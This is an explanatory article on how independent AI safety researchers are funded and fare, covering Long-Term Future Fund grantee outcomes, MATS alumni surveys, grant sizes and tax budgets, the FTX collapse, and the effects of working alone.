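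The success rate alone doesn't show how good the grants were, because it counts every success equally. A fund whose grants each have a 5% chance of being worth 100 units fails 95% of the time but averages 5 units per grant, while a fund that makes only safe grants worth 1 unit each averages 1. But a fund that chose badly could also have a 5% success rate, with successes worth only 1 unit each. Sempere's categories compare grants with what people expected of them, so one result "more successful than expected" could have been worth more than all the others together, or very little.

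Small samples make the program even harder to judge. Suppose that one research grant in 100 produces work worth $10 million and the others produce nothing. The average grant is then worth $100,000, well above what most of them cost. A review of 23 randomly chosen grants would have about a 79% chance of including no large success, in which case the program would look worthless. If the review included one success, the average would be about $435,000, more than four times the true value. Judging the program by Turner or Wentworth has the same problem and is also biased, since people remember them because their work attracted attention.

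It's also hard to know how much of a success to credit to the grant. Turner already had a university place and income from teaching. Miles had about $12,000 a year from supporters on Patreon. Bloom would probably have looked for money elsewhere and then for a job. Each grant may have given its recipient more time or an earlier start, rather than making all the later work possible. A grant could also have mattered more than it appears if it kept someone in the field who would otherwise have given up.

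The fund's records could have provided a better test. The bar for funding had risen by August 2023, so an applicant with an average score of 2.7 could get a grant in one period and be rejected in another, more because of the fund's finances than because of the applicant. Comparing the later work of funded and rejected applicants with similar scores would give a rough estimate of the grants' effect on applicants near the bar. It wouldn't cover the strongest researchers, whom the fund would have supported in either period, and some rejected applicants would have found other funders. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison.

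## What happens to people after the grant?

Most grants to individuals run out within a year. Researchers then need another grant, a job, a place in a doctoral program or some other source of income. A few start organizations, and some leave the field. Nobody seems to have published a survey of how many Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) grantees took each route.

The nearest substitute is a search by a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, who spent about 20 minutes looking up roughly 18 people with early-career grants from the fund. At least 14 were doing work the commenter considered clearly relevant to AI safety, effective altruism or catastrophic risks. The commenter couldn't work out what the other four were doing. This is mildly reassuring for anyone who worries that grants draw people into a field with no room for them. But as another reader pointed out, the fund's grantees are the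 most persistent and accomplished applicants, so they are the least likely to have trouble finding a place in the field.

### Ten grantees from early 2021

The Long-Term Future Fund's May 2021 report is old enough that later records show what some of the grantees did next. Excluding those who ran courses, podcasts or academic labs, the report lists ten people whom the fund paid for their own research or study on risks from AI. The table follows them mainly through the fund's later reports.

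| Recipient | What the 2021 grant paid for | Known next step |
|---|---|---|
| John Wentworth | $35,000 for alignment research | More grants, same agenda |
| Alexander Turner | $30,000 for alignment research | More grants |
| Adam Shimi | $60,000 for alignment research and a change of field | Another grant |
| David Reber | $3,273 for alignment research | Doctoral study at Columbia, with another grant |
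| David Manheim | $80,000 for research on the structure of AI risks | Founded an organization, with another grant |
| Amon Elders | $250,000 for a doctorate | Five offers of doctoral places |
| Tegan McCaslin | $80,401 for research on AI forecasting | Unknown |
| Marc-Everin Carauleanu | $2,491 for a paper or blog post | Unknown |
| Anonymous | $33,000 for alignment research | Unknown |
| Anonymous | $41,869 toward the last years of a doctorate | Unknown |

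Five of the ten grantees received more money on the fund's recommendation. Grant reports make further funding look more common than it is, because people who find jobs usually stop appearing in them. The four grantees whose outcomes are unknown may include people with excellent jobs.

A grantee can also follow more than one of these routes. Reber's first grant paid for work on an idea from Michael Cohen, a doctoral student at Oxford. Reber soon stopped working with Cohen, and according to Bergal and colleagues, the fund gave James Bernardi $28,320 in July 2021 to take over the project. Reber stayed in the field, and by the end of the year he was studying for a doctorate in AI. The fund gave him $20,000 to free up time for reading about AI safety and finding mentors.

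Bergal and colleagues explained in their report on late 2021 that Manheim had planned to work with Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which wanted him but had no way to pay him. Partly for that reason, he was starting his own organization in Israel, ALTER, and the fund offered him $70,000 to work there for six months.

Renewals became harder to get for researchers with little to show for earlier grants. Joe Collman received his third grant, $35,000, in July 2021. He had found a new problem with AI safety via debate, a proposal in which AI systems argue against each other and a person judges the result. Adam Gleave, who evaluated the application, thought this was valuable but would usually expect a clearer record after several years of funding. He gave Collman the benefit of the doubt because the research was risky by design, and warned that concrete output would count for more next time.

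Since the Long-Term Future Fund closed, grantees who want another year of funding have to apply elsewhere. Where applicants had agreed, the fund passed almost all of its open applications to Lightcone Commons. Applicants to the new Transformative AI Fund have to convince people who may never have seen their earlier work.

### What surveys of MATS alumni add

MATS, the mentoring program, has asked its alumni about their careers several times.

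| Survey | Respondents | Response rate | Working independently |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early to mid-2024, first four programs | 72 | 46% | 29% |
| Late 2024, one group of 36 | 18 | 50% | 33% |
| Third quarter of 2025, all groups | 123 | not given | not given |

In the first of these surveys, MATS found that 49% of respondents had jobs or internships in alignment and another 29% were doing alignment research independently, so 78% of respondents were still in the field. But more than half of the alumni didn't answer. The share among all alumni could be anywhere from 36%, if none of the non-respondents worked on alignment, to 90%, if all of them did.

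The late 2024 survey is the smallest, but its respondents were the most like LTFF grantees. After the ten-week main program, some participants continue their research for another four months. To choose them, MATS looked at mentors' endorsements, research plans and whether the person had secured independent funding, which generally came from the LTFF or Open Philanthropy. About five months after the spring 2024 extension ended, the 18 people who replied were in these situations:

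- Six were doing independent research.
- Four were pursuing doctorates.
- Three had no job or other paid position.
- About three worked at established organizations.
- One was building skills in industry, outside AI safety.
- One had co-founded a safety organization, Decode Research.

The number at established organizations is uncertain because MATS reported 6% in one place, for technical safety organizations, and about 17% in another, apparently for a wider category. With only 18 respondents, those percentages represent one person and three people.

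Few of them had planned on independent research as a career. Near the end of the extension, almost all of those surveyed hoped to join an existing organization. Several tried to get safety jobs at the leading AI companies, but MATS found no clear case of anyone succeeding, although one person joined such a company in a technical role unrelated to safety. Some were doing independent research while they looked for a permanent position. A survey that counts them as "working independently" therefore groups them with people who chose to work that way.

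MATS saw the three alumni's unemployment as a partial failure of its own support. It thought people struggled to find work when they had no backup plan, had trouble moving from a supervised program to an industry role, or lacked technical skills and research experience.

The newest survey has more respondents but is less useful here. MATS described it as heavily skewed toward engaged and successful alumni, and some of the employment figures are hard to believe. Of the 18 respondents from the latest group, 94% supposedly worked at an AI safety organization and 100% at a frontier lab (a company that builds the most advanced AI systems). Both figures can be true only if nearly everyone was counted in both categories. The written summary instead gives 50–80% or more for safety organizations.

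In the same survey, about 18 of the 20 respondents from the three oldest groups in the analysis reported receiving funding after the program, compared with about 16 of the 63 from the four newest. The newer alumni had had less time to apply, and MATS counted a blank answer as no funding, so the difference doesn't show that grants had become scarce.

In a 2026 announcement, MATS reported that 80% of its pre-2025 alumni were working directly in AI safety or security, and that 10% had co-founded safety startups that were still active. LTFF grantees as a whole have probably done less well. About 2,200 people applied to MATS's summer 2026 program and about 120 received offers, or roughly one in 18, while the LTFF funded more than a third of its applicants in 2022 and early 2023. MATS also gives people a mentor, colleagues and a reference, which a stipend doesn't. But some LTFF grantees were experienced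 researchers who didn't need such a program, and others had already been through MATS.

Figures like these depend heavily on who is counted. The organizers of one online alignment course looked up all 342 participants instead of relying on those who answered a survey. They found 123 people (36%) working roughly full-time on AI safety, up from 18 people when the course accepted them.

### From a software job to a research program

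Jay Bailey had three and a half years of experience as a software engineer, a computer science degree from a university ranked around 1,000th, and almost no background in machine learning. He asked the LTFF for a six-month upskilling grant at 50%, 75% or 100% of his pay as a contractor. The fund chose 75% and added money for tutoring and computing.

Jay Bailey described the first five months in a forum post. He had planned about 25 hours of concentrated work a week but worked about 20 hours a week in total, most of them concentrated. Before starting, he asked people at companies where he hoped to work what he needed to know, and learned that he could skip much of the mathematics he had planned to study first. He began with reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, then switched to transformers, the design behind modern language models, because he saw the field moving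 that way. The switch helped him get into MATS, where his cohort included at least three doctoral students from top-20 universities.

One grantee still owed the fund six to eight weeks of study because he didn't want to count time MATS was already paying him for. After that, he hoped to become a research engineer at an alignment organization or on DeepMind's safety team. His Plan B was another grant, for independent research on how models work internally, and his Plan C was to write clearer explanations of other people's research.

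Bailey thought that learning the same material without a grant would have taken much longer. In his account, the upskilling grant led to a competitive program, but the account ends before he had found a job, so it doesn't show whether the grant led to a career.

### Four years, then back to software

At least one person funded through Paul Christiano's private offer to support people who wanted to work on alignment later left the field. *I'm leaving AI alignment* (2020) describes a programmer's four years of trying to enter it from Kagoshima, in southern Japan. He experimented with interrupting reinforcement learning systems as a research student, then worked part-time while writing software that he hoped would impress possible employers. Christiano paid for nine months of his work between January 2019 and January 2020. The programmer had settled on $5,000 a month, which had to cover social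 insurance and savings for periods without funding.

During that time he built one program based on an alignment proposal, drew up 23 possible research projects, chose one, and studied the basics of machine learning for the third time. The results didn't persuade Christiano to continue. The LTFF and another fund then rejected him. AI Safety Camp accepted him and picked his proposal for one of its teams, but he couldn't find the money to take part.

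He blamed only himself. He knew less mathematics and machine learning than most of his competitors, had missed the best events for meeting researchers, and hadn't built relationships with people who could vouch for him. He thought his biggest strategic mistake was trying to produce results and get hired from the start instead of spending two years learning the basics. He later decided that projects might have been a good way to learn after all, if he had kept to one area and not started from scratch each time.

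He may be judging himself too harshly. For family reasons he couldn't move to a city with many alignment researchers, and he knew of no organization that would hire him remotely. Better planning would have improved his knowledge but only partly made up for his location.

He decided to return to software, where he could tell whether something worked. Research had always left him doubting whether it was useful. He still coordinated applications for the next AI Safety Camp from October 2020 to January 2021.

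### A grantee who founded an organization

Marius Hobbhahn, who received two LTFF grants in 2022, also went through MATS. He now runs Apollo Research, which tests AI models for scheming and other dangerous behavior. "Apollo almost certainly would not have happened without MATS," he wrote in a testimonial that MATS used to recruit for its summer 2026 program. Other organizations with founders from MATS include Timaeus, Simplex and Leap Labs.

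Hobbhahn's testimonial is unusually direct evidence, because founders know better than outsiders what they would have done otherwise. The LTFF's money may still have been important, since Apollo might have needed both the grants and the program.

### Is independent work a career risk?

Soon after FTX collapsed, a researcher at the safety nonprofit FAR AI set out the main argument that independent research is a career risk. Someone who spends a couple of years on it and produces few papers or software tools has little to put on a résumé, while someone who completes a mediocre doctorate at least has the title, which many employers value. Independent research was becoming the default for people who wanted to stay in the field but couldn't get a full-time position, so a lot of people were taking this risk without having chosen it.

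Interviews with employers support only part of this. In late 2025 MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, mostly in technical AI safety. Organizations had too few senior people to supervise newcomers, so a bad hire was a serious problem. Interviewees most trusted their own experience of working with a candidate, or a strong reference from someone whose judgment they knew, ahead of credentials, job interviews and even publications. They gave academic references little weight because, as one said, "every professor says their students are brilliant".

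By this account, a mediocre doctorate under a supervisor whom nobody in AI safety knows wouldn't help much with AI safety employers. But two years of working alone could be just as bad, since nobody can give a detailed reference for work they never saw. The programmer in Kagoshima had this problem with funders. Another independent researcher, in London, spent nine months building skills and a few more months on research, and came close to getting jobs at DeepMind and the alignment company Conjecture, but got neither. Independent researchers who collaborate with established people have much better prospects, even without a title.

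The interviews recorded the impressions of a small group that MATS chose, and MATS has an interest in the finding that mentored programs prepare people well for jobs. Its alumni gave a more mixed picture in the 2025 survey, and visible credentials apparently still mattered to many of them. When asked how the program had helped them, 32 named better research or technical skills, 30 a stronger résumé, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor.

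Some jobs also formally require a doctorate. Aryeh Englander worked at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, a large research center with ties to the US government, and couldn't lead an AI safety project there without one. In 2021 the LTFF gave him $100,000 so that he could work half-time and study at a university with little name recognition elsewhere. Evan Hubinger, who evaluated the application, considered it marginal, since the fund was paying largely for a title that mattered to Englander's employer but perhaps very little to others. Later that year the fund gave Chad DeChant $90,000 to finish a computer science doctorate, partly because many of the jobs he wanted, which combined technical safety with policy, required one. A doctorate in another field may not be enough, as Shimi found when he looked for alignment jobs during the pandemic.

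The argument also compares unequal amounts of time. A doctorate usually takes at least three or four years, so a person can try independent research for six months, fail, and still start one. Four of the 18 people in the small MATS survey had started or returned to doctoral study. One person who replied to the FAR AI researcher noted that many doctoral programs accept fewer than 10% of applicants, and thought grants for independent alignment research were easier to get than money for most other independent research.

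The risk depends largely on what the person could do before the grant. Bailey and the programmer in Kagoshima could both go back to software, though with some lost income and experience. One MATS alumnus thought they would have become a better engineer by staying in their old job, and AI companies often want years of industry experience for work on their production systems. The argument seems right for a recent graduate who spends two years working alone, because they have neither that experience nor a higher degree.

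### Would they have got there anyway?

Funders choose people who already look likely to succeed, so grantees would do better than rejected applicants even if the money had no effect. Gleave considered this when he reviewed the LTFF's doctoral grants. He expected that the fund had usually helped people start sooner without changing where they ended up, because most talented researchers could get doctoral funding elsewhere.

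Elders was a possible exception. He needed funding to secure an offer in the UK, but after Brexit he was ineligible for most of the usual sources, and waiting for the others would have delayed him by a year. He received five offers, including from Oxford and Cambridge. A candidate that strong might well have found a place the following year, so the grant's most certain effect was to let him start a year earlier.

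When a grantee gets a job, the benefit to the field also depends on who would have been hired instead. Suppose that 10 of 20 grantees get jobs in AI safety, and six of them would have got those jobs without a grant. The grants made a difference for only four people. If each of the four took a position that would otherwise have gone to someone almost as good, the field gained only the difference between the two candidates. This can happen when employers are short of supervisors, because additional qualified applicants don't create more jobs. Grantees who found organizations, however, can add positions.

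Asking people what influenced them helps only if the survey also reaches those who left the field. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* describes Coefficient Giving's 2020 and 2023 surveys of a few hundred people who worked on catastrophic risks or seemed likely to, including employees of AI companies. This method can identify grants that successful people remember as important, but it can't show how many others received similar grants and gave up.

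### When the next job is at an AI company

Funders disagree about whether a job at a leading AI company is a good outcome, even when the grant clearly led to it. *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research* quotes Oliver Habryka, who worried about Anthropic's approach when he explained why Lightcone was closing its offices. He thought Anthropic was relying on being "the good guys" and planned to gain influence by doing a lot of capabilities research, which makes AI systems more powerful, and then to be more careful than its competitors once AI became really dangerous. If that plan is a mistake, a talented grantee who joins the company may make things worse.

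Another LTFF manager thought, with weak to moderate conviction, that safety work at the big companies was a good or even great idea, but was fairly opposed to other roles there. A third manager knew people who were interviewing for Anthropic's capabilities teams simply because they wanted a reasonably secure job close to safety work. He suspected that many of the people the fund couldn't afford to support would have been less likely to join an AI company if they had received a grant.

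On his view, some of the fund's successes were people who didn't take such a job, and no list of employers would reveal them.

The available numbers rarely separate these cases. In the 2024 MATS survey, about 35 respondents worked in alignment jobs and one worked on capabilities. Someone at MATS later put the ratio at about eight to one, based on the organization's tracking of alumni careers. People in capabilities jobs may have been less willing to answer the survey, or more alumni may have moved into those jobs afterwards. A review of about 650 people from nine fellowships in AI safety and related fields counted roughly 30 of them, or 4.5%, working at frontier companies outside the safety teams. Its author judged the roles quickly from public profiles and offered to check them again.

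## What is it like to live on short grants?

Someone living on a six-month grant has to plan for when the money stops, so one attraction of a job at an AI company is that the pay continues. How much that matters depends on their savings, their family and where they live.

Sam, a physics-trained programmer in Oxford, was well placed to live on a short grant. According to *My emotional reaction to the current funding situation*, Sam asked the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) for about £40,000 and received all of it. This covered six months' pay at the level of an earlier startup job, plus a few expenses. The money arrived in a single payment and roughly doubled Sam's savings. Sam had already lived cheaply for about a year without work, lived on a canal boat, and could use an office for free two days a week. Sam felt safe "while the funding continues" and expected to manage afterwards.

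Staying motivated was harder. If Sam produced nothing, the only penalty would be not getting the next grant. Sam had been unable to write for months and doubted that the work would bring anyone closer to solving alignment. Sam organized a retreat instead, because that was at least measurable.

A married parent of two who was interested in alignment work ruled out grants of six to twelve months as far too insecure. A mid-career reader wrote in the post *Grantees how do you structure your finances and career* that they could see why a new graduate might take a one-year grant, but that depending on a new one every year offered "essentially zero job security".

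### Why renewal decisions come so late

A researcher on a six-month grant who applies for more money early has little work to show, but waiting leaves little time to get an answer before the grant ends. The LTFF's median response time in 2022 and early 2023 was 29 days. At that pace, someone who applied after five months would hear back just as the money ran out. Some applicants waited four months for an answer, which would leave this researcher without pay for three months.

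The LTFF also judged renewals more strictly than first applications. Adam Gleave, then one of its managers, said in a Long-Term Future Fund discussion in December 2020 that the fund was willing to back projects that would probably fail, but wouldn't keep funding a project that had clearly failed. He expected most grants to individuals to end without a renewal, because they paid for a career change or a single project.

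This approach makes sense for a fund, which can spread its failures over hundreds of grants, but it is riskier for a researcher, who has only one career. A questioner in the same discussion worried that people would return to more secure work when their grants ended. Oliver Habryka, another fund manager, shared the worry and said the fund hadn't found a great solution.

### Waiting for an answer

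The median wait doesn't show how long the slowest decisions take. In *reflections on my time on the long term future fund*, Asya Bergal gave a mean of 54 days across the fund's history, nearly twice the recent median. A few very slow decisions can produce a gap like that. For example, if nine applicants wait 29 days and the tenth waits nine months, the mean is about 54 days.

Zhang (2023), in *Long-Term Future Fund Ask Us Anything (September 2023)*, gave similar response times, with a median of about one month and a mean of about two, and called them "obviously very bad". The fund still promised on its website to answer within eight weeks, and typically within four. One critic pointed out that the average included many easy decisions, and that some applicants had to send several emails after the deadline to learn anything.

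Bergal blamed the fund's structure. Most managers gave it 3–10 hours a week on top of another job. When the fund replaced its three yearly rounds with rolling applications, each application had its own deadline, and nobody had the authority to make a busy volunteer meet it. Applications then rose from 211 in 2020 to 878 in the year to March 2023. After FTX collapsed, money was scarcer and each decision was harder.

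Most applicants may still have been content. On an anonymous feedback form, people who applied to EA Funds, the LTFF's parent organization, rated the processing time 4.58 out of 5. The manager who reported this didn't know what share of applicants had filled in the form, and acknowledged that a few very long waits made the experience much worse.

JJ Hepburn was one of those who waited. His organization, AI Safety Support, coached newcomers to the field, and it ran out of money before the LTFF reached a decision. The LTFF was itself short of money, but a donor who could have paid for another year assumed that the fund's managers had found some problem, and hesitated. Hepburn learned of the fund's shortage only after giving up, too late to tell the donor.

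The same thing could easily happen to an individual, because there were few other places to apply. In the discussion Zhang hosted, someone at Open Philanthropy estimated that only around 10% of the LTFF's higher-rated applicants had also applied there. A manager expected that if the others applied, Open Philanthropy would take many months to answer or send most of them back to the LTFF. Open Philanthropy had only one person working full-time on grants for technical AI safety.

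Another applicant to EA Funds published a complaint after staff repeatedly missed the dates they had promised for an update. The applicant admitted relying too much on the grant, but said the promises had encouraged this. Staff would have helped more by saying plainly that the decision might take six months, because the applicant could then have looked for other work.

### How funders set the amount

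A guest manager at the LTFF described the usual offer in 2023 as about six months of funding to try alignment research at the fund's standard 70% of industry pay, with more support if it went well. The discount was "basically to prevent grift". The standard rate stayed at 70% even after a successful first grant, although managers sometimes paid more.

They also adjusted the percentage for high and low earners. Someone who could make $300,000 in industry would probably get less than 70%, while someone who could make $50,000 might get all of it or more. The guest manager also considered local living costs and whether the applicant had a family.

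Jay Bailey, the software engineer who received 75% of his contractor's pay, spent days agonizing over how much to ask for. He wasn't sure he would have accepted 50%, but he took 75% "with no reservations". Sam asked for their old salary, got 100% of it, and suspected that the fund would have paid another 20%. Applicants who don't know what funders usually pay can therefore lose a lot of money by asking for too little.

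The rule was hardest to apply to people at universities. A reader asked why the fund didn't match academic pay, since so many grantees were doing academic-style research. One manager replied that part of professors' compensation is prestige and tenure, which the fund couldn't provide. Zhang said the managers disagreed about how much to pay doctoral students. Giving them 70% of an industry salary would look strange beside their classmates' stipends, but the usual university rate would leave them worse off than other grantees, even if their work was more valuable, and many of the students cared little about academic prestige.

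### A year's budget in the United States

The table is an illustration, not tax advice. It shows a single person in a state without income tax who receives $40,000 for six months, a yearly rate equal to 70% of an industry salary of about $114,000. It assumes the whole grant counts as self-employment income and uses approximate 2026 federal tax rates. The figures for insurance ($500 a month) and equipment are guesses.

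| | Second grant starts at once | Second grant starts after three months | No second grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grant income in the year | $80,000 | $60,000 | $40,000 |
| Equipment | $2,000 | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| Self-employment tax | $11,000 | $8,200 | $5,400 |
| Federal income tax | $5,800 | $3,600 | $1,300 |
| Health insurance | $6,000 | $6,000 | $6,000 |
| Left to live on | $55,200 | $40,200 | $25,300 |
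| Per month | $4,600 | $3,350 | $2,100 |

The middle column shows a researcher who waits three months for an answer. They receive about $6,700 a month while funded, but can spend only half of that per month on average over the year. Their income before tax is also just over half of the industry salary, not 70%. When the first grant ends, they need about $11,600 saved to cover three months of living costs and insurance, plus any tax still due. Somebody who moved to an expensive city based on the monthly figure would struggle to afford it.

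Self-employment tax, which pays for Social Security and Medicare, is the largest deduction in two of the columns. Steven Byrnes, who had worked through the numbers for his own project, argued in the Long-Term Future Fund discussion that the tax was less of a disadvantage than it looked. An employer and employee together pay about as much in payroll tax, so an institution that hired him with the same grant would have to pay that tax and would also take overhead. He thought he was better off staying self-employed.

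His point holds for a fixed pot of grant money, but not for someone comparing an $80,000 stipend with an $80,000 salary, because the employer pays its half of the tax, about $6,100, on top of the salary. Many employers also contribute to health insurance and a pension.

### Pensions, visas and places that money can't easily reach

The budget includes nothing for retirement. Saving 10% of the year's income in the middle column would reduce the monthly amount to about $2,900. A researcher in their twenties may be happy to put off saving for a year, but doing so through several years of short grants adds up to a real loss. Insurance also depends on the country, and Sam didn't need to buy any in Britain.

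Virtual research institutes can solve part of the problem. Gavin Taylor, a board member of one such institute, IGDORE, explained that they can formally employ independent researchers, which may give the researchers access to healthcare or welfare benefits. They usually charge less overhead than a university and let researchers choose their own work. Byrnes thought avoiding the paperwork could justify the overhead if the funder paid a little more to cover it.

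Visa problems are hard to fix because most work visas require an employer, and a stipend doesn't provide one. A researcher may have the money to move to a city with many colleagues but no right to live there. One response is to gather somewhere with easier rules. Manifund lists an office in Serbia for frugal AI safety researchers, and the office's organizer advertises favorable visa policies, especially for Chinese and Russian citizens.

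Researchers who stay in their home country can also have trouble getting funded. Lightcone Commons has its own company for awkward payments, but even it warns applicants in Russia and India that a grant is unlikely. This is a waste, because a stipend lasts longer where living costs are low. For this reason, an LTFF manager wanted more applications from outside the English-speaking countries and Western Europe. The manager thought the fund had supported few projects in developing countries mainly because few relevant ones had applied.

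### What happened to FTX's grantees

Korbinian Kettnaker began a four-year doctorate in the philosophy of computer science at Cambridge in October 2022. The FTX Future Fund had awarded him $158,000 for tuition and living costs but hadn't yet paid it. On November 11, FTX filed for bankruptcy, and the fund's staff resigned and warned that it probably wouldn't honor its commitments. Howcroft (2023) reported in *Collapse of FTX deprives academics of grants, stokes fears of forced repayment* that his college gave him until January 31 to find other funding. He couldn't, so he left the next day with his place on hold.

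Grantees who had already received their money feared having to return it. Under US bankruptcy law, a court can order recipients to return payments that a company made in the 90 days before it filed, which is called a clawback. In February 2023 FTX asked people who had received money from its bankrupt companies to return it by the end of the month, and threatened legal action against those who didn't. FTX didn't mention the Future Fund specifically, so grantees couldn't be sure whether the request applied to them.

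About a dozen recipients of between $100,000 and $2 million contacted one bankruptcy lawyer. None of those he spoke to had received a formal demand, and many planned to wait. Howcroft also spoke to a grantee in the United States who was trying to return more than $150,000. Even waiting was difficult for someone living on a stipend, who could either spend the money on rent and risk owing it later or set it aside and have nothing to live on. *Thoughts on legal concerns surrounding the FTX situation*, a guide for grantees, acknowledged that some people needed to know at once whether they could pay their rent.

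In *Open Phil is seeking applications from grantees impacted by* the FTX collapse, Open Philanthropy invited applications from people with unpaid grants and from those who wanted to set their FTX money aside to return it. It applied its usual standard, which it expected to raise, and warned that it might reject a sizeable share of applications.

A reader suggested that Open Philanthropy could promise to cover any clawbacks instead, which might cost little and save many people from worry. Its staff didn't expect to offer this. Another reader explained that such a promise could encourage lawsuits, because a graduate student with no money is hardly worth suing unless a rich funder will cover the claim.

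For most grantees, the threat of a lawsuit seems to have ended in November 2024. According to *The FTX bankruptcy statute of limitations has expired*, FTX's two-year deadline for filing claims after its bankruptcy passed that month, apparently without an extension. Anyone whom FTX hadn't sued, and who hadn't signed an agreement to extend the deadline, should therefore be safe, at least in the United States. A recipient in New Zealand thought a six-year limit might apply there, but doubted that FTX's lawyers would bother pursuing a small grant. Another recipient, who also thought their grant too small to be worth a lawsuit, gave all of it to charity after the deadline passed.

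This was an extreme case, but an ordinary funder can also run short of money between approving a grant and paying it. A grantee who resigns from a job or signs a lease before the money arrives takes that risk.

### Was this funding unusually hard to get?

Living on short grants was probably unusually easy compared with other independent scholarship. The LTFF funded 30% of the applications it received in the year to March 2023, and wanted applicants to spend only a few hours on each. An experienced nonprofit fundraiser guessed that even a two-month wait was shorter than at 80% of foundations, and that three to six months was typical. John Wentworth had few complaints when he described the job in 2021 in *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency*.

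Short grants can be hard to live on even when each one is easy to get, because researchers have to keep renewing them. A funded doctoral student may win four years of support in one competition, while a researcher on six-month grants has to win eight grants to cover the same period. If each renewal had an 80% chance of success, the chance of getting all seven renewals would be only 21%. With one-year grants, which need three renewals, it would be 51%. The 80% figure is invented, and a researcher who does well early probably has better chances later. But the calculation shows why someone could find the field's funders generous and still decide not to depend on them.

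### What would make it more secure?

Longer grants would help most because they would leave fewer gaps and let people begin work that takes more than a few months to show results. Funders would have to keep paying for some projects that had clearly failed, although grantees can return unspent money if their plans change, and some LTFF grantees did. The funder also needs reserves. In mid-2023 the LTFF had about one month's spending in the bank, so it could hardly have promised anyone two years. Some researchers don't want a long commitment. Sam considered asking for a year but chose six months, mainly for fear of over-committing.

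Tapering off the payments would be much cheaper. Suppose a fund gives ten people $40,000 each for six months, declines to renew five of them, and pays those five half their stipend for another two months. This would cost about $33,000, or 8% of the original grants, and each of the five would have some income while looking for a job. No alignment funder seems to have offered this as a standard term. It deserves a trial, especially for people who left a job to take the grant.

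Faster answers help applicants, but Hepburn argued in *Uncommon career advice* that "certainty is more important than speed". An applicant who expects an answer in 90 days and gets it in 85 is better off than one who expects it in 30 and gets it in 35. Hepburn thought publishing average response times could even make things worse, because an applicant who has waited longer than average still can't tell whether the answer will come tomorrow or in another month.

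By that standard, Lightcone Commons' fixed rounds are better than rolling applications, if it keeps to its dates. The Transformative AI Fund accepts applications at any time and hasn't yet committed to a response time. EA Funds warns that applicants who can't get money in time may settle for a doctorate or a safer job. For renewals, it could promise a decision at least two months before the current grant ends, provided the researcher applied by a set date. This would require only some organization and would remove much of the three-month gap in the budget above.

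Researchers can also protect themselves with part-time work. Two days a week at the industry salary in the budget would earn about $11,400 before tax in three months, almost what the person needs to get through the gap. But this takes up two-fifths of their research time, and contracts aren't always available when a grant ends. Keeping a full-time job is safer still, but leaves little energy for research. One programmer with a comfortable remote job was too tired after work to write about alignment, which made it hard to produce the evidence that would persuade a funder to pay for full-time research.

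## Does working alone harm the research?

Isolation may make independent research worse, which matters more to a funder than the strain that insecure income puts on the researcher. Most of the evidence comes from people who have worked alone, and they disagree mainly about who can do it well.

### Hobbhahn's paradox

Before he founded Apollo Research, Marius Hobbhahn spent about a year doing independent research alongside his doctorate and advised many people who were considering it. In *Some advice on independent research*, he argued that independent researchers need to be able to choose an agenda, do the research, stay disciplined, and notice and correct their own mistakes. Doctoral students and employees usually have mentors who make sure they learn these skills. People who already have the skills can often get a job at an existing institution, and people who don't have them yet are unlikely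 to do good research alone, so at first glance hardly anyone should be an independent researcher.

Hobbhahn thought there were many exceptions:

- No organization is working on the person's agenda. His main example was John Wentworth.
- There are more capable people than jobs.
- The person already has some research training, such as a master's or doctoral student who takes on an alignment project on the side. Hobbhahn considered this the most obvious case for projects of less than a year.
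- The person can't work full-time, or wants to live somewhere without a suitable employer.
- The person mainly wants to learn. People who asked Hobbhahn about independent research often realized as they talked that they would rather understand and replicate existing work than produce something new.

Most of these exceptions explain why a capable person might end up working alone, but they don't make an inexperienced person more likely to succeed. Someone with an unusual agenda, no job offer and little training still has nobody to point out their mistakes.

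Hobbhahn also described how he thought a project typically goes wrong. Someone writes a proposal that looks plausible to a person with general knowledge of alignment, and a funder approves it. The researcher makes some early progress, then meets bigger obstacles than expected and narrows the project to get around them. The narrower version is still too ambitious, so they pick one small part of the original question. They are making progress on it when the grant is about to end, so they publish what they have. Readers are encouraging about the preliminary findings, but the researcher is dissatisfied and moves on to something else.

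Nobody in this case was lazy or dishonest, but the researcher needed someone to tell them in the first month that the question was too big. The funder's approval meant only that the question sounded reasonable. Hobbhahn therefore advised people to write a two- or three-page plan before starting and ask someone more senior whether one person could realistically carry it out.

The story is his guess at the usual pattern, and many doctoral projects probably shrink the same way. But a doctoral student whose first project shrinks to nothing usually has time for another, while a researcher on a six-month grant has to ask for more money with an unfinished write-up as the main evidence.

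### Can people become senior researchers on their own?

The researcher at FAR AI who considered independent work a career risk also thought it was a poor way to train people. The researcher believed that the field's biggest shortage was of senior researchers who could lead teams and start organizations, and that junior people would rarely reach that level without working with very experienced colleagues. The researcher couldn't think of another field in which beginners worked without supervision or a clear structure.

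One reply was that Albert Einstein produced his 1905 papers in such conditions, and that people can more easily work alone in a field that hasn't yet settled on its methods. On this view, most people working alone would produce nothing useful, but a few might found a paradigm. Einstein is a weak example because he had studied physics at university and discussed his ideas with friends. One genius's success is also little evidence of how often working alone succeeds.

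Two other people drew opposite lessons from the history of AI safety. One pointed out that former employees of existing labs had founded Anthropic, Redwood Research and the Alignment Research Center, which suggests that organizations are the best place to train leaders. The other, in the December 2020 discussion with Bergal and colleagues, argued that the founders of existing safety organizations had no mentors in AI safety and less support than independent researchers had by then. Both could be right, since someone can learn how to run a research project from colleagues who know nothing about alignment. If so, a new grantee with several years of research experience elsewhere needs much less supervision than a recent graduate.

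Joseph Bloom, who studied decision transformers on an LTFF grant, is probably the best example of someone who became senior by this route. According to Manifund's *Regranting in 2026 now more than ever* (2026), he had been working independently for six months when, in July 2023, two of its funders gave him $25,000 for another six. He released SAE Lens, a software library for studying the inside of AI models, and worked with DeepMind on a related project, Gemma Scope. He now leads work on model transparency at the UK's AI Security Institute.

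Bloom's career shows that a newcomer can advance quickly without an employer, but he didn't work entirely alone. He worked with Neuronpedia, another project that Manifund had funded, on tools that many researchers now use. Manifund chose him as one of its best results, so his case can't show how many others tried the same thing and failed.

### Slow correction of mistakes

Working alone can let researchers' mistakes go uncorrected for longer, weaken their motivation and leave them without practical help. The uncorrected mistakes probably harm the research most.

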